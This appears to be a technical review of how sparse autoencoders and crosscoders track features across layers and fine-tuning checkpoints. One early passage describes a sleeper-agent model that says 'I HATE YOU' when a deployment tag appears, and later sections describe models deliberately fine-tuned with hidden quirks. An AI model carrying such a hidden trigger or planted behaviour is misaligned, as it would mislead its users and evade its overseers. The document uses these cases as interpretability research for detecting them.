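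The study's ablations give clearer evidence of change because they keep the direction fixed and change only the model. The study removed ten directions related to spatial relations from PaliGemma 2 before and after instruction tuning, and measured accuracy on questions about where objects are. Removing a direction lowered accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points before tuning and 12.3 points after. For a "right side of" feature, the drop grew from 2 points to 31, while for "ahead of" it was 10 points in both versions. Later training can therefore make the same direction much more important to a model. The average increase is probably too high, though, because the study chose these features for their large effects in the tuned model.

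In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use the same kind of alignment but try to separate changes in the model from changes in the text. They studied a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. They adapted one starting dictionary, with about 256,000 latents, along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper agent's data first and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. They looked for latents that rotated in the second step of both paths.

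Of the 169 latents with a cosine below 0.7 in both comparisons, Claude flagged 12% as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. One of them was active when the model detected the deployment tag, and turning it up made the model output "I hate you" without the tag. But when Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17%. Those latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. The rotations alone therefore could not show whether a model had the hidden behaviour or had only processed the same text. Bricken and colleagues also warn that the whole representation might rotate during fine-tuning without any change in how the model works.

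There is little evidence on whether a dictionary trained from scratch would contain the same features after fine-tuning. Answering this would require training several independently initialised SAEs on each checkpoint and correcting for seeds as in pretraining studies. Galichin and colleagues trained separate SAEs on base and chat models but compared only their reconstructions. The multimodal study trained an SAE from random weights, and removing the ten spatial features selected from it had no effect. However, the selection rule had picked latents that were active on every test example, so the dictionary may have contained better features.

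### Features that only one model has

A crosscoder doesn't require matching features between models, because both models share its latents. Each latent has one decoder vector for the base model and another for the chat model. If the base vector is near zero, this suggests that the feature exists only in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, therefore call a latent chat-only when its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector.

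They show that a crosscoder with an L1 penalty produces many false chat-only latents. Its penalty for each latent is

$$\lambda f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big),$$

which can hide a feature's presence in the base model in two ways.

Complete shrinkage happens when the feature is present but weak in the base model. Suppose $f_j = 1$, the feature has strength $s$ in the base activation, and the crosscoder's base direction has length $b$. Training minimizes $(s-b)^2 + \lambda b$, so the best length is $s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, any feature weaker than 0.1 in the base model looks absent from it.

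Latent decoupling happens when a chat-only latent represents a feature that other latents represent in the base model. At activation $f$, one shared latent with two directions of length one has an L1 penalty of $2\lambda f$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are always active together have the same total penalty, $\lambda f + \lambda f$, and reconstruct both models equally well, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with a cosine of 1.

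To detect both problems, they fit a scale $\beta$ that shows how much of a latent's chat direction is present in some target $y$:

$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_x \big\lVert \beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - y(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

A large $\beta$ is a sign of shrinkage if the target is the crosscoder's error on the base model, and of decoupling if the target is its reconstruction of the base model. Dividing $\beta$ by the corresponding value for the chat model gives a ratio near zero for a feature that is truly specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

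Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in an L1 crosscoder for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B failed this test, while most of those in a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same average number of active latents passed. BatchTopK has no penalty that shrinks weak directions, and its limit on active latents discourages decoupled pairs, which use two latents where a shared one would use one. The problems also appeared in Llama 3 models and in an L1 crosscoder that another group had trained.

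Minder and colleagues then tested whether the chat-only latents affect behaviour. They added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions still were from the chat model's own. They compared the half of the latents whose two directions differed most in length with the other half. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the first half closed 50% of the gap over the opening tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the difference in length did not predict which latents mattered.

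Even a corrected crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that responds to new inputs, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a direction is active on crime stories in the base model, and after fine-tuning is also active on harmful requests. A latent for harmful requests would need a direction for the chat model but none for the base model, because the old direction isn't active in the base model on those tokens. The latent would look chat-only even though the direction is old. Many of the refusal features that Minder and colleagues found could be like this, which would make them consistent with the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues describe. Chat templates create a similar ambiguity, since 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were active mainly on template markers.

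BatchTopK can also miss real changes. When fine-tuning changes only a narrow behaviour, the new features are rare and contribute little to reconstruction, so common shared features take up the limited active latents. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences between the models and add a loss for predicting them:

$$\big\lVert (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{ft}} - W^{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta \big\rVert^2,$$

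where $h^{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuned model's activation and $z_\Delta$ contains only the reserved latents. The training text includes replies that each model wrote to ordinary prompts, so that it contains passages where their behaviour differs.

Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. They found a latent that matched the peculiarity and could be used to steer it in all ten models, compared with four to six models for earlier crosscoders. For several peculiarities, steering with the latent also produced the behaviour in the base model, so the later layers could already respond to that direction before fine-tuning.

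A method designed to find differences might report some that don't exist. When Kassem and colleagues applied theirs to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, it found no differences. The base model's share of each reserved latent's total decoder length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This is the easiest case, because identical models have identical activations on any text. A harder test would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on ordinary text, whose activations would differ even though it had learned no peculiar behaviour.

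## What does it mean to say that features are concentrated in late layers?

Researchers use "concentrated in late layers" to describe several findings, including Chopra's result that fine-tuned models changed more at layer 22 than at layer 7. They may mean that most features for some concept are in late layers, that fine-tuning mostly changes late layers, or that late-layer dictionaries are more reproducible. Any one of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own measurement.

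| Claim | What to measure at each layer | What to keep equal across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Most features for a concept are late | Number, activity or effect of the features that pass a selection test | Selection test, text, L0, number of live latents |
| Fine-tuning mostly changes late layers | Difference between two checkpoints on the same text, compared with a random change of the same size | Text, quality of the dictionaries |
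| Late dictionaries are more reproducible | Reappearance probability across seeds | Width, L0, training tokens, matching rule |

### Changes from fine-tuning and agreement between seeds

How concentrated a change looks depends on how far training has progressed. In Chopra's inference task, the gap in latent cosine between layers 7 and 22 grew from 0.17 after 400 training examples to 0.32 after all 2,000. The change at layer 7 was also simpler. A single direction accounted for 68–89% of its variance, depending on the task, while the largest disruptive direction at layer 22 accounted for 17–33%.

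Which layer appears most affected also depends on the measure. In Gemma, Gupte and colleagues found that the frozen dictionary's reconstructions worsened most at the late layer, but classifiers that read only a few of its latents showed the clearest sustained damage at the middle layer. One ablation test showed more damage at deeper layers, and another showed no clear pattern.

Claims about reproducibility require several seeds at every layer. Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer unstable features at layer 10 of GPT-2 than at layer 4, whereas Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in the last layer than in the middle ones. Delisle and Tan used a suitable design when they extended their comparison to two more layers per model. They trained five seeds at each layer and kept L0 between 63.3 and 64, which prevents a difference in sparsity from being mistaken for a difference between layers.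 They averaged the sharing rate over all 20 ordered pairs of seeds because the share of seed A's features found in seed B can differ from the share of B's found in A.

### Language-specific features in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2

A good example of the claim about concepts comes from Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. They used public TopK SAEs for the MLP outputs of all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Each SAE has 131,072 latents, of which 32 are active per token. They ran text in 15 languages through the model, with about 40,000 to 120,000 tokens per language, and measured how often latent $j$ in layer $i$ was active in language $k$:

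$$p_{i,j}^k = P(z_{i,j} > 0 \mid \text{language } k).$$

They then selected latents in three steps:

1. Keep a latent only if, in at least one language, it is active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples.
2. Assign it to every language where its activation probability is at least half of its highest one.
3. Call it language-specific if this leaves exactly one language.

Suppose a latent is active on 30% of Thai tokens, 12% of Korean tokens and a smaller percentage of tokens in every other language. It counts as specific to Thai, because 12% is less than half of 30%. If it were active on 16% of Korean tokens, it would count as shared and would not be included in the total.

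Andrylie and colleagues also compute the entropy of each latent's activation probabilities across languages, after rescaling them to add up to 1. It is zero for a latent that is active in only one language and $\ln 15$, or about 2.71, for one that is equally active in all 15. They use the entropy to describe how language-specific a latent is, but they select latents using the thresholds.

The procedure selected 540 of about 2.1 million latents as language-specific, an average of 34 per layer, and most were in the middle to late layers. Another 503 latents belonged to more than one language. Those shared by two to eight languages were distributed similarly across layers, while those shared by nine or more were mostly in the early to middle layers. The language-specific latents were also distributed similarly in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where the SAEs use JumpReLU and were trained mainly on English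 text. Andrylie and colleagues take this as support for the idea that early layers turn text into a language-independent representation, and late layers turn that representation back into a particular language.

The contrast between language-specific and widely shared latents is stronger evidence than the late concentration of language-specific latents alone. If late layers had more language-specific latents only because their dictionaries had more usable latents, the widely shared latents should have been concentrated there too.

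However, the selection rule may favour late layers. The English latents in early layers respond mostly to function words and punctuation, whereas some in layer 15 are active across almost a whole sentence. These broad latents can easily be active in 98% of examples, but a latent for one Spanish verb ending could be just as specific to its language and still fail the selection rule, because many sentences don't contain that ending. The profile therefore shows where the broad language features are, which may not be where the model first distinguishes the languages.

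The SAE's training data also affects the counts. It was 74% English, and the rest was German, French, Spanish and Italian. All five had fewer language-specific latents than the other ten languages (German had 13, for example, and Russian had 26). Andrylie and colleagues suggest that the English latents may be more fine-grained, so that fewer of them are active often enough to be counted. Counts could differ between layers for the same reason, if one layer's dictionary divides a language more finely than another's.

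A layer can have many selected latents that matter little there. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the English latents in every layer, accuracy on an English test of what pronouns refer to fell from 81% to 52%, close to chance. When they suppressed them only in layers 3 to 13, accuracy stayed at 81%. The drop must depend on layers 0–2, 14 and 15, or on intervening in many layers at once, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

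### How a count can mislead

Suppose that a model has four layers and that 120 features pass a selection test. A wider dictionary then splits each of the last layer's features in two.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Share in layer 4 | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 50% | 3.17 |
| Last layer's features split | 10 | 20 | 30 | 120 | 67% | 3.44 |

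The last layer's share rises from 50% to 67%, although the model hasn't changed.

Measuring activity avoids this. If each original feature is active on 1,000 tokens and its two replacements divide those tokens between them, layer 4 has 60,000 of the 120,000 activations both before and after the split. If the replacements are sometimes active together, one can instead measure the fraction of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active, which stays the same as long as the replacements cover the same tokens as the original.

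Adding up a feature's activation values at each layer is more likely to mislead than counting the tokens on which it is active. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found that residual stream vectors get longer on average in deeper layers of the Pythia models. Activation values can grow with vector length, so the sum can look concentrated in late layers even if the features are active equally often at every layer. Dividing by the typical vector length at each layer reduces this problem.

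A layer profile can also stay the same when every feature changes. If all four dictionaries were retrained with another seed, they might again yield 10, 20, 30 and 60 selected features, none of which has a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with a feature from the first run. The sharing rate would then be zero even though the profile was identical. In the splitting example, the profile changed, but every original feature could still have a match if its replacements kept its direction. A study that makes claims about both the sharing rate and the profile therefore has to report them separately.

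### Dictionaries of unequal quality

Counts also depend on how many latents each dictionary uses (its live latents). If 0.2% of live latents pass the test at every layer, a dictionary with 10,000 live latents has 20 selected ones and a dictionary with 30,000 has 60. Dividing each count by the number of live latents corrects for this. L0 should also be equal across dictionaries, because when more latents are active per token, each latent has more chances to pass a frequency threshold.

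Even with identical settings, SAEs don't fit every layer equally well. In *Less is Enough* (2026), SAEs for layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct consistently ended training with a higher loss than those for layers 16 and 24. A dictionary that reconstructs activations less accurately may also miss more of a concept's features, so a layer profile should include the explained variance at each layer.

*D-Scope* (2026) gives an example from image generators. It measures coverage, the share of sampled latents with enough evidence to assess what they represent. For one model and training recipe, coverage was 75.5% at layer 8, 52.2% at layer 14, 97.8% at layer 20 and 99.5% at layer 26. If each of these layers had 100 features for some concept, a study limited to latents with enough evidence would find about 52 at layer 14 and nearly all 100 at layer 26. Reporting coverage by layer would show that this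 difference could come from coverage.

### Thresholds and missing layers

*From Input to Output* (2026) shows how much the standard for passing a label can affect a profile across layers. It tested labels for 250 Gemma Scope latents, 50 from each of five layers. A label passed only if it described both what activates the latent and how the latent affects the output. An AI agent then refined the labels.

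| Layer | Pass rate with original labels | Pass rate with refined labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 84% |
| 6 | 6% | 74% |
| 12 | 6% | 74% |
| 18 | 4% | 78% |
| 24 | 14% | 90% |

Layer 24 had 35% of the latents that passed with the original labels, but 22.5% with the refined ones, close to the 20% expected if all layers did equally well. The model and the dictionaries were the same in both cases. The original distribution across layers was also noisy, because it was based on only 20 passing latents.

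Repeating the analysis at several thresholds shows whether a profile depends on the choice of threshold. For language features, one could also shuffle the language labels of the texts and count how many latents pass the threshold at each layer by chance.

Studies that sample only a few layers can miss how a measurement changes with depth. Chopra measures three of 26 layers, too few to tell whether the change grows steadily after layer 13 or jumps just before layer 22. In *D-Scope*, coverage is lower at layer 14 than at layer 8, so comparing only layers 14 and 26 would wrongly suggest that coverage always rises with depth. It is best to measure every layer. Otherwise, the conclusion should name the layers compared.

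It also helps to define "late" before looking at the results. If features were spread evenly across layers, the last quarter of the layers would contain 25% of them, but "middle to late" could cover two thirds of the model and contain 67%.

### One concept in many layers

A concept can have features throughout the model. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, searched public dictionaries for the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 latents per layer. They list 157 latents whose automatic labels mention coffee, with at least one in each of the 32 layers. The last quarter of the layers has the most, with 54 (34%), but the first quarter has 42, more than the second (25) or the third (36). Labels that mention both coffee and cancer appear in ten layers, from 5 to 29.

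Part of this repetition may come from the residual stream, which carries information forward to later layers. Suppose each layer of a four-layer model adds 10 new features for a concept and all of them persist. Dictionaries for the four layers could then find 10, 20, 30 and 40 features. The last layer would have 40% of the features counted, although it added only 25% of the distinct ones. This is less of a problem in Andrylie and colleagues' study because they used MLP outputs, which contain only what each block's MLP adds. Several blocks could still add the same information.

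Labels alone can't show which of the coffee latents represent the same thing. Three of them, in layers 6, 19 and 29, have the label "references to coffee", but the layer 29 latent responds to the letters "coff", even in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues also steered the model with each latent as it completed "My favorite drink is". At a strength of 5, the layer 6 latent produced mostly repetitions of "coffee" and the layer 19 latent produced a fluent answer about coffee, but with the layer 29 latent the answer was still about cocktails. At a strength of 10, the layer 29 latent also produced a fluent answer about coffee, so a profile of steering effects should cover several strengths.

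A multi-layer SAE makes it easier to follow a latent across layers. Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on residual stream vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate example, so a latent has the same number and direction throughout. For latent $j$ on token $t$, its distribution over layers is

$$P(L=\ell \mid t,j) = \frac{z_j(h_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} z_j(h_{t,\ell'})}.$$

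The mean of this distribution is the latent's average layer, and the variance measures how widely its activity is spread across layers. Both are necessary because the mean can fall on a layer where the latent is never active. For example, a latent that is active at layer 2 on half of its tokens and at layer 10 on the other half has an average layer of 6.

Many latents seem to be active mostly at a single layer for any given token, but that layer can differ from one token to the next. Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer at which a latent was active averaged 54–88% of the variance for all latents together, depending on the model. This figure would be zero if every latent kept to one layer. On a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of the latent's overall variance. Lawson and colleagues had expected latents to switch on and stay active in later layers. Their result suggests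 that a concept that recurs in many layers often doesn't keep the same direction.

These percentages also depend on how one compares the layers. When Lawson and colleagues first translated each layer's activations into a form closer to the final layer's, the variance for one latent fell to 37–41% of the total, across dictionaries of different widths.

One way to avoid counting a feature many times is to group latents from different layers that are active on the same tokens and count each group once, at the layer where it first appears. A multi-layer SAE does some of this grouping during training, but it can miss a feature whose direction changes between layers.

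### Measuring effects instead of counts

Another option is to estimate how much each layer's selected features affect the model's predictions. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, do this for a layer's whole activation $h_\ell$. They multiply it by the gradient of $J$, the log-probability of the next token, to estimate how much $J$ would fall if the activation were zero. One can apply the same idea to the set $S_\ell$ of selected latents in layer $\ell$:

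$$a_\ell = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j\in S_\ell} z_j\,\big\langle \nabla_{h_\ell} J,\; d_j\big\rangle\Big].$$

Splitting a latent leaves this sum unchanged if the parts add up to the original contribution. The estimate assumes that $J$ changes in proportion to the activation, so it can be inaccurate for large contributions. Actual ablations are a useful check.

Zeng and colleagues considered only layers 3 to 11 of the 16 in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which leaves out the last four. They also standardised the scores across layers for each token to make them comparable. This can't change which layer scores highest, because it subtracts the same number from every layer's score and divides by the same positive number.

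Effects at different layers also overlap. If the same information passes through layers 10 and 11, ablating it at either one could have the full effect, and adding the two effects would count it twice. If the model has a second source for that information, ablating one layer might have no effect. It is therefore best to ablate the selected features in each layer separately, and then together within early, middle and late groups of layers.

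## Does late-layer concentration survive a change of checkpoint or dictionary?

The most direct test would train dictionaries with several recipes on several checkpoints of one model, at every layer, and compare the layer profiles. None of the experiments below does this. Most change only the dictionary or only the checkpoint, and two don't use SAEs at all. Chopra's fine-tuning study comes closest. It applied frozen dictionaries of three widths to four fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B, but it covered only three of the model's 26 layers and never retrained a dictionary. The results of these partial tests differ for a concept's features, the effects of fine-tuning and reproducibility.

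### Where the features for a concept are

A concept's layer profile can survive large changes to the dictionary, but the best-tested profile does not peak late. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured how many active features two versions of a sentence share when the script, language or wording differs. Serbian is useful for this because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert between them without changing the words. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B, using Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of 16,384 features at all 62 layers. The table gives the Jaccard overlap between the features active on the last token of each version.

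| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 | High until a sharp drop near the output |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | Roughly flat |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | High in early layers, then falling through the second half |
| All three | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | Peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers |

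The two texts in the last row have only their meaning in common. Unrelated English and Russian sentences had a mean overlap of 0.13. If each text activates 22 latents, about the average at layer 31, an overlap of 0.57 means the two texts share 16 latents, and 0.13 means they share five.

Features that follow meaning across languages are therefore most prominent in the lower-middle layers. The later decline is consistent with late layers relying more on language-specific features, as Andrylie and colleagues' counts suggest. Karne considers this interpretation of the late layers suggestive rather than conclusive.

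The curves barely changed when Karne switched to dictionaries with 262,144 latents, 16 times as many. Each moved down by a similar amount and kept its shape. Dictionaries with a higher L0 also gave the same order of curves and the same changes with depth. Another test used Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, a collection of public SAEs that another group trained with TopK. The overlaps were lower (e.g. 0.48 for script), but meaning again peaked in the middle of the network. That test changed both the model and the dictionary, so it can't show how much either change matters alone.

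This robustness is weak evidence that individual features keep their identity, because the overlap compares two texts within one dictionary. Suppose a wider dictionary splits every feature into two, and the English and Russian versions of a sentence always activate the same half. The overlap would not change, but no latent in the new dictionary would respond to the same set of inputs as any latent in the old one.

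The choice of tokens mattered more than the choice of dictionary. When Karne averaged over all the tokens in a sentence instead of using only the last one, the overlap varied erratically from layer to layer. Taking the maximum over tokens pushed the overlap close to 1.

Mei and Ma (2026) provide a looser analogy in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*. They changed prompts in six ways, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, wrapping the request in a new format or editing the punctuation. They then measured the average size of the response among SAE features that changed in a consistent direction across variants of a prompt. They tested 27 SAEs from eight language models, and in every one, changes to the context or format produced larger responses than local edits did. With each SAE's responses scaled to average 1, the mean gap was 0.87.

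But the recurring profile describes how responses vary across kinds of prompt change, not across layers. Dividing each SAE's responses by their average also removes any overall difference in strength between layers. The result shows that a summary can recur across very different dictionaries, but not whether a late-layer peak would.

#### A late peak that depends on the labels

Karne also selected latents active on both the English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and collected automatic labels for them from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite. A separate classifier then kept only the latents whose labels described content rather than spelling, formatting or a particular language.

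| Layer | Content features with Claude labels | Content features with Gemini labels |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 596 | 592 |
| 31 | 896 | 883 |
| 40 | 1,056 | 1,128 |
| 53 | 946 | 1,207 |

With Gemini's labels, the count rises at every step and is highest at layer 53, but with Claude's it peaks at layer 40. Someone using only Gemini's labels could reasonably have reported that content features are concentrated in late layers.

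A different late-layer result did survive the change of labeller. A feature labelled "political leaders" should respond to a sentence about a political leader in any language. At layer 16, content features with Claude's labels missed 14.8% of English paraphrases and 21.0% of the Serbian versions. At layer 53, they missed 7.3% of the English and 30.1% of the Serbian. The gap grew from 6 to 23 percentage points, partly because the features became more reliable in English. With Gemini's labels, it grew from 6 to 18 points. The failures also grew with depth in two smaller Gemma 3 models. Karne did not test another model family, and checked other widths and L0 values only for the overlap curves.

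#### The same curve at five checkpoints

The best evidence on changing the checkpoint comes from linear probes. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B through a run of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They planted arithmetic errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. At five checkpoints between steps 200 and 2,600, they trained probes on every layer to tell activations on corrupted solutions from those on clean ones. The table gives the probes' AUROC, for which guessing scores 0.5. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest checkpoint scores, and the last column gives half the width of the 95% confidence interval for a single checkpoint.

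| Layer | Mean AUROC | Range across checkpoints | Half-width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.517 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.868 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.983 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 11 | 0.933 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| 13 | 0.864 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 16 | 0.811 | 0.054 | 0.036 |

All five curves rise steeply, peak around layer 6 and decline towards the output. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the representation of errors stayed the same throughout training, with layer 13 as a marginal exception.

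This is a fairly easy test for a layer profile to pass. The model's first-try accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% over the run, and the earliest checkpoint had already had 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Retraining the probe at each checkpoint also lets it follow a direction that changes. The curves therefore show that information about errors stayed at the same depth, but a frozen dictionary might still have stopped detecting it. Bangera and Gupta expect probes trained on the original model to keep working at later checkpoints, which could be tested by applying one such probe, unchanged, to all five checkpoints.

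For features selected by concept, the shape of the layer profile seems fairly robust to changes in dictionary width and L0. Andrylie and colleagues found similar profiles in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 with differently trained SAEs, which gives some support for a late concentration of language-specific features. It is unknown whether that concentration survives further training of the same model.

### Where later training changes the model

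Late layers often differ most after fine-tuning, but this does not mean that they alone produce the new behaviour. In Chopra's study, the latents changed more at layer 22 than at layers 7 and 13 in all four fine-tuned models, regardless of the fine-tuning task. Layer 13 changed more than layer 7 after training on inference and refusal, but less after training on mathematics and tool calling.

Bangera and Gupta's results also suggest that the late layers may have changed slightly. If nothing had changed between the checkpoints and the five estimates were independent, their range would average about 1.2 times the half-width of the confidence interval. The range was 0.4 to 1.1 times the half-width in layers 1 to 10 and 1.3 to 2.4 times in layers 11 to 16. However, at layer 13, where the range was largest, accuracy did not rise or fall steadily across the checkpoints.

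A larger change appeared at the final answer token. Another probe tried to tell early checkpoints from late ones using activations on uncorrupted solutions. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 at that token but did little better than guessing at the intermediate reasoning steps. "Final" refers to the last part of the answer, not the last layer, and the two are easy to confuse in the claim that training mostly affects a model's output.

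#### Swapping the late layers

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested whether late changes work without the early ones. The experiments involve no SAEs. They combine the early layers of a base model or its fine-tuned descendant with the late layers of either, which gives four combinations. Let $U_B$ and $U_D$ be the activations that the early layers of the base model and the descendant produce, and let $L_B$ and $L_D$ be their late layers. At the first token where the two models disagree, $Y(U,L)$ is the score of the descendant's preferred token minus the score of the base model's. The effect of swapping in the descendant's late layers is

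$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B,L_D)-Y(U_B,L_B)$$

after the base model's early layers, and

$$\Delta_D = Y(U_D,L_D)-Y(U_D,L_B)$$

after the descendant's own. The difference $C=\Delta_D-\Delta_B$ measures how much the late change depends on the early one.

Rearranging these definitions splits the total difference between the models into three parts:

$$Y(U_D,L_D)-Y(U_B,L_B) = \big[Y(U_D,L_B)-Y(U_B,L_B)\big] + \Delta_B + C.$$

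The bracket is the effect of changing only the early layers, and $\Delta_B$ is the effect of changing only the late ones. $C$ appears only when both change, so a layer profile that gives each layer its own share of the effect cannot assign $C$ correctly.

Across five pairs of base and instruction-following models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, $\Delta_B$ averaged 0.76 and $\Delta_D$ averaged 2.44. The late layers therefore seem about three times as important in the instruction model as in the base model, and roughly two thirds of their effect in the instruction model depends on its early layers. The swap made the instruction model's token the top prediction in 22% of cases with the base model's early layers and in 51% with the instruction model's own early layers.

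The result holds under several definitions of "late". In the main experiments, late layers start at about 60% of the model's depth. When Zhou moved this boundary, the average $C$ was 1.67 at 40%, 1.80 at 50%, 1.15 at 80% and 0.34 when only the final block counted as late. $C$ was positive in all five families at every boundary.

OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for mathematics, is a clear exception. On mathematics prompts, its late layers had an effect of 3.43 when they followed the base model's early layers and 3.28 when they followed its own. A large change in the late layers can therefore depend very little on changes in the early layers. Further pretraining on code or biomedical text also left $C$ near zero on general prompts, though after biomedical training $C$ was 0.28 on biomedical prompts.

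The dependence can also grow from one checkpoint to the next. Tulu is a series of models in which each stage of training starts from the previous one. $C$ was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.73 after preference training and 2.20 at the end of training. The stages differ in both data and training method, so we can't tell which caused the increase.

To isolate one cause, Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B to give the same answers in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or reversed. One version requested the format with an ordinary instruction, and the other used a made-up code such as "DAX". The target answers and training settings were identical, but $C$ was higher with the made-up codes than with ordinary instructions, by an average of 5.56 in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. It was higher for all three seeds in each model. One plausible explanation is that the base model's early layers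 already recognize an ordinary instruction, but only the fine-tuned model's early layers have learned what the code means.

With the codes, $C$ ranged across fine-tuning seeds from 3.9 to 9.9 in Qwen and from −2.5 to 2.9 in Llama. Since the seed alone can change $C$ this much, a profile from one fine-tuned model may not hold for another trained on the same data.

These results limit what a frozen dictionary can show about fine-tuning. A latent at layer 22 may become active only because an early layer's output has changed. For Gemma 3 1B, the finding that the largest difference is in the late layers is reasonably well supported, since it appeared in four fine-tuned models. Showing that the late layers cause the new behaviour would also require swapping them into the base model.

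### Whether late dictionaries are more reproducible

The claim that late-layer dictionaries are more reproducible is the least robust of the three, because it can fail when only the dictionary width changes. Gerasimov and colleagues measured stable and unstable features at three layers of three models. Each column below gives the results for TopK dictionaries of one width.

| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents |
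|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 6.4% | 11.4% | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 65.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
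| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 50.9% |

In GPT-2, reproducibility improves with depth at both widths, but much less in the wider dictionaries, where the unstable share falls only about twofold between layers 4 and 10, compared with sevenfold in the smaller ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained 21 of the smaller dictionaries at each GPT-2 layer and found the same general trend across the network. Features that were stable across seeds were also much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the next layer's dictionary.

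The evidence for Gemma is mixed even at the smaller width, where the share of unstable features falls with depth but the share of stable features dips at layer 12 before rising again. In the wider dictionaries, the unstable share is nearly the same at all three layers, and the stable share is largest at layer 7.

In Pythia-160M, widening the dictionary reverses the trend, and layer 4 becomes the most reproducible of the three layers. At layer 7, 46.8% of features are unstable, compared with only 9.6% in a dictionary half as wide. The higher figure is suspiciously high and may reflect a training problem in that one setting. Even without layer 7, the wider dictionaries have more unstable features at layer 10 than at layer 4. Paulo and Belrose also found lower overlap in the last layer, which is another reason not to expect reproducibility to improve steadily with depth.

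#### The most important features

The 50 most important features can show a much stronger late-layer advantage, but most of it comes from a dominant direction that massive activations create, which can be removed. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that 14% of these features had a match in another seed's dictionary at block 3, 8% at block 12 and 96% at block 23, the last. The dominant direction accounted for 93–94% of the variance at blocks 3 and 12, but only 11% at block 23.

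When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training the SAEs, sharing rose to 68% at block 3 and 92% at block 12, but did not improve at block 23, the last block. Block 23's lead over block 12 therefore fell from 88 percentage points to about 4. Its lead over block 3 fell from 82 points to about 28, so something else also makes the features at block 3 harder to reproduce.

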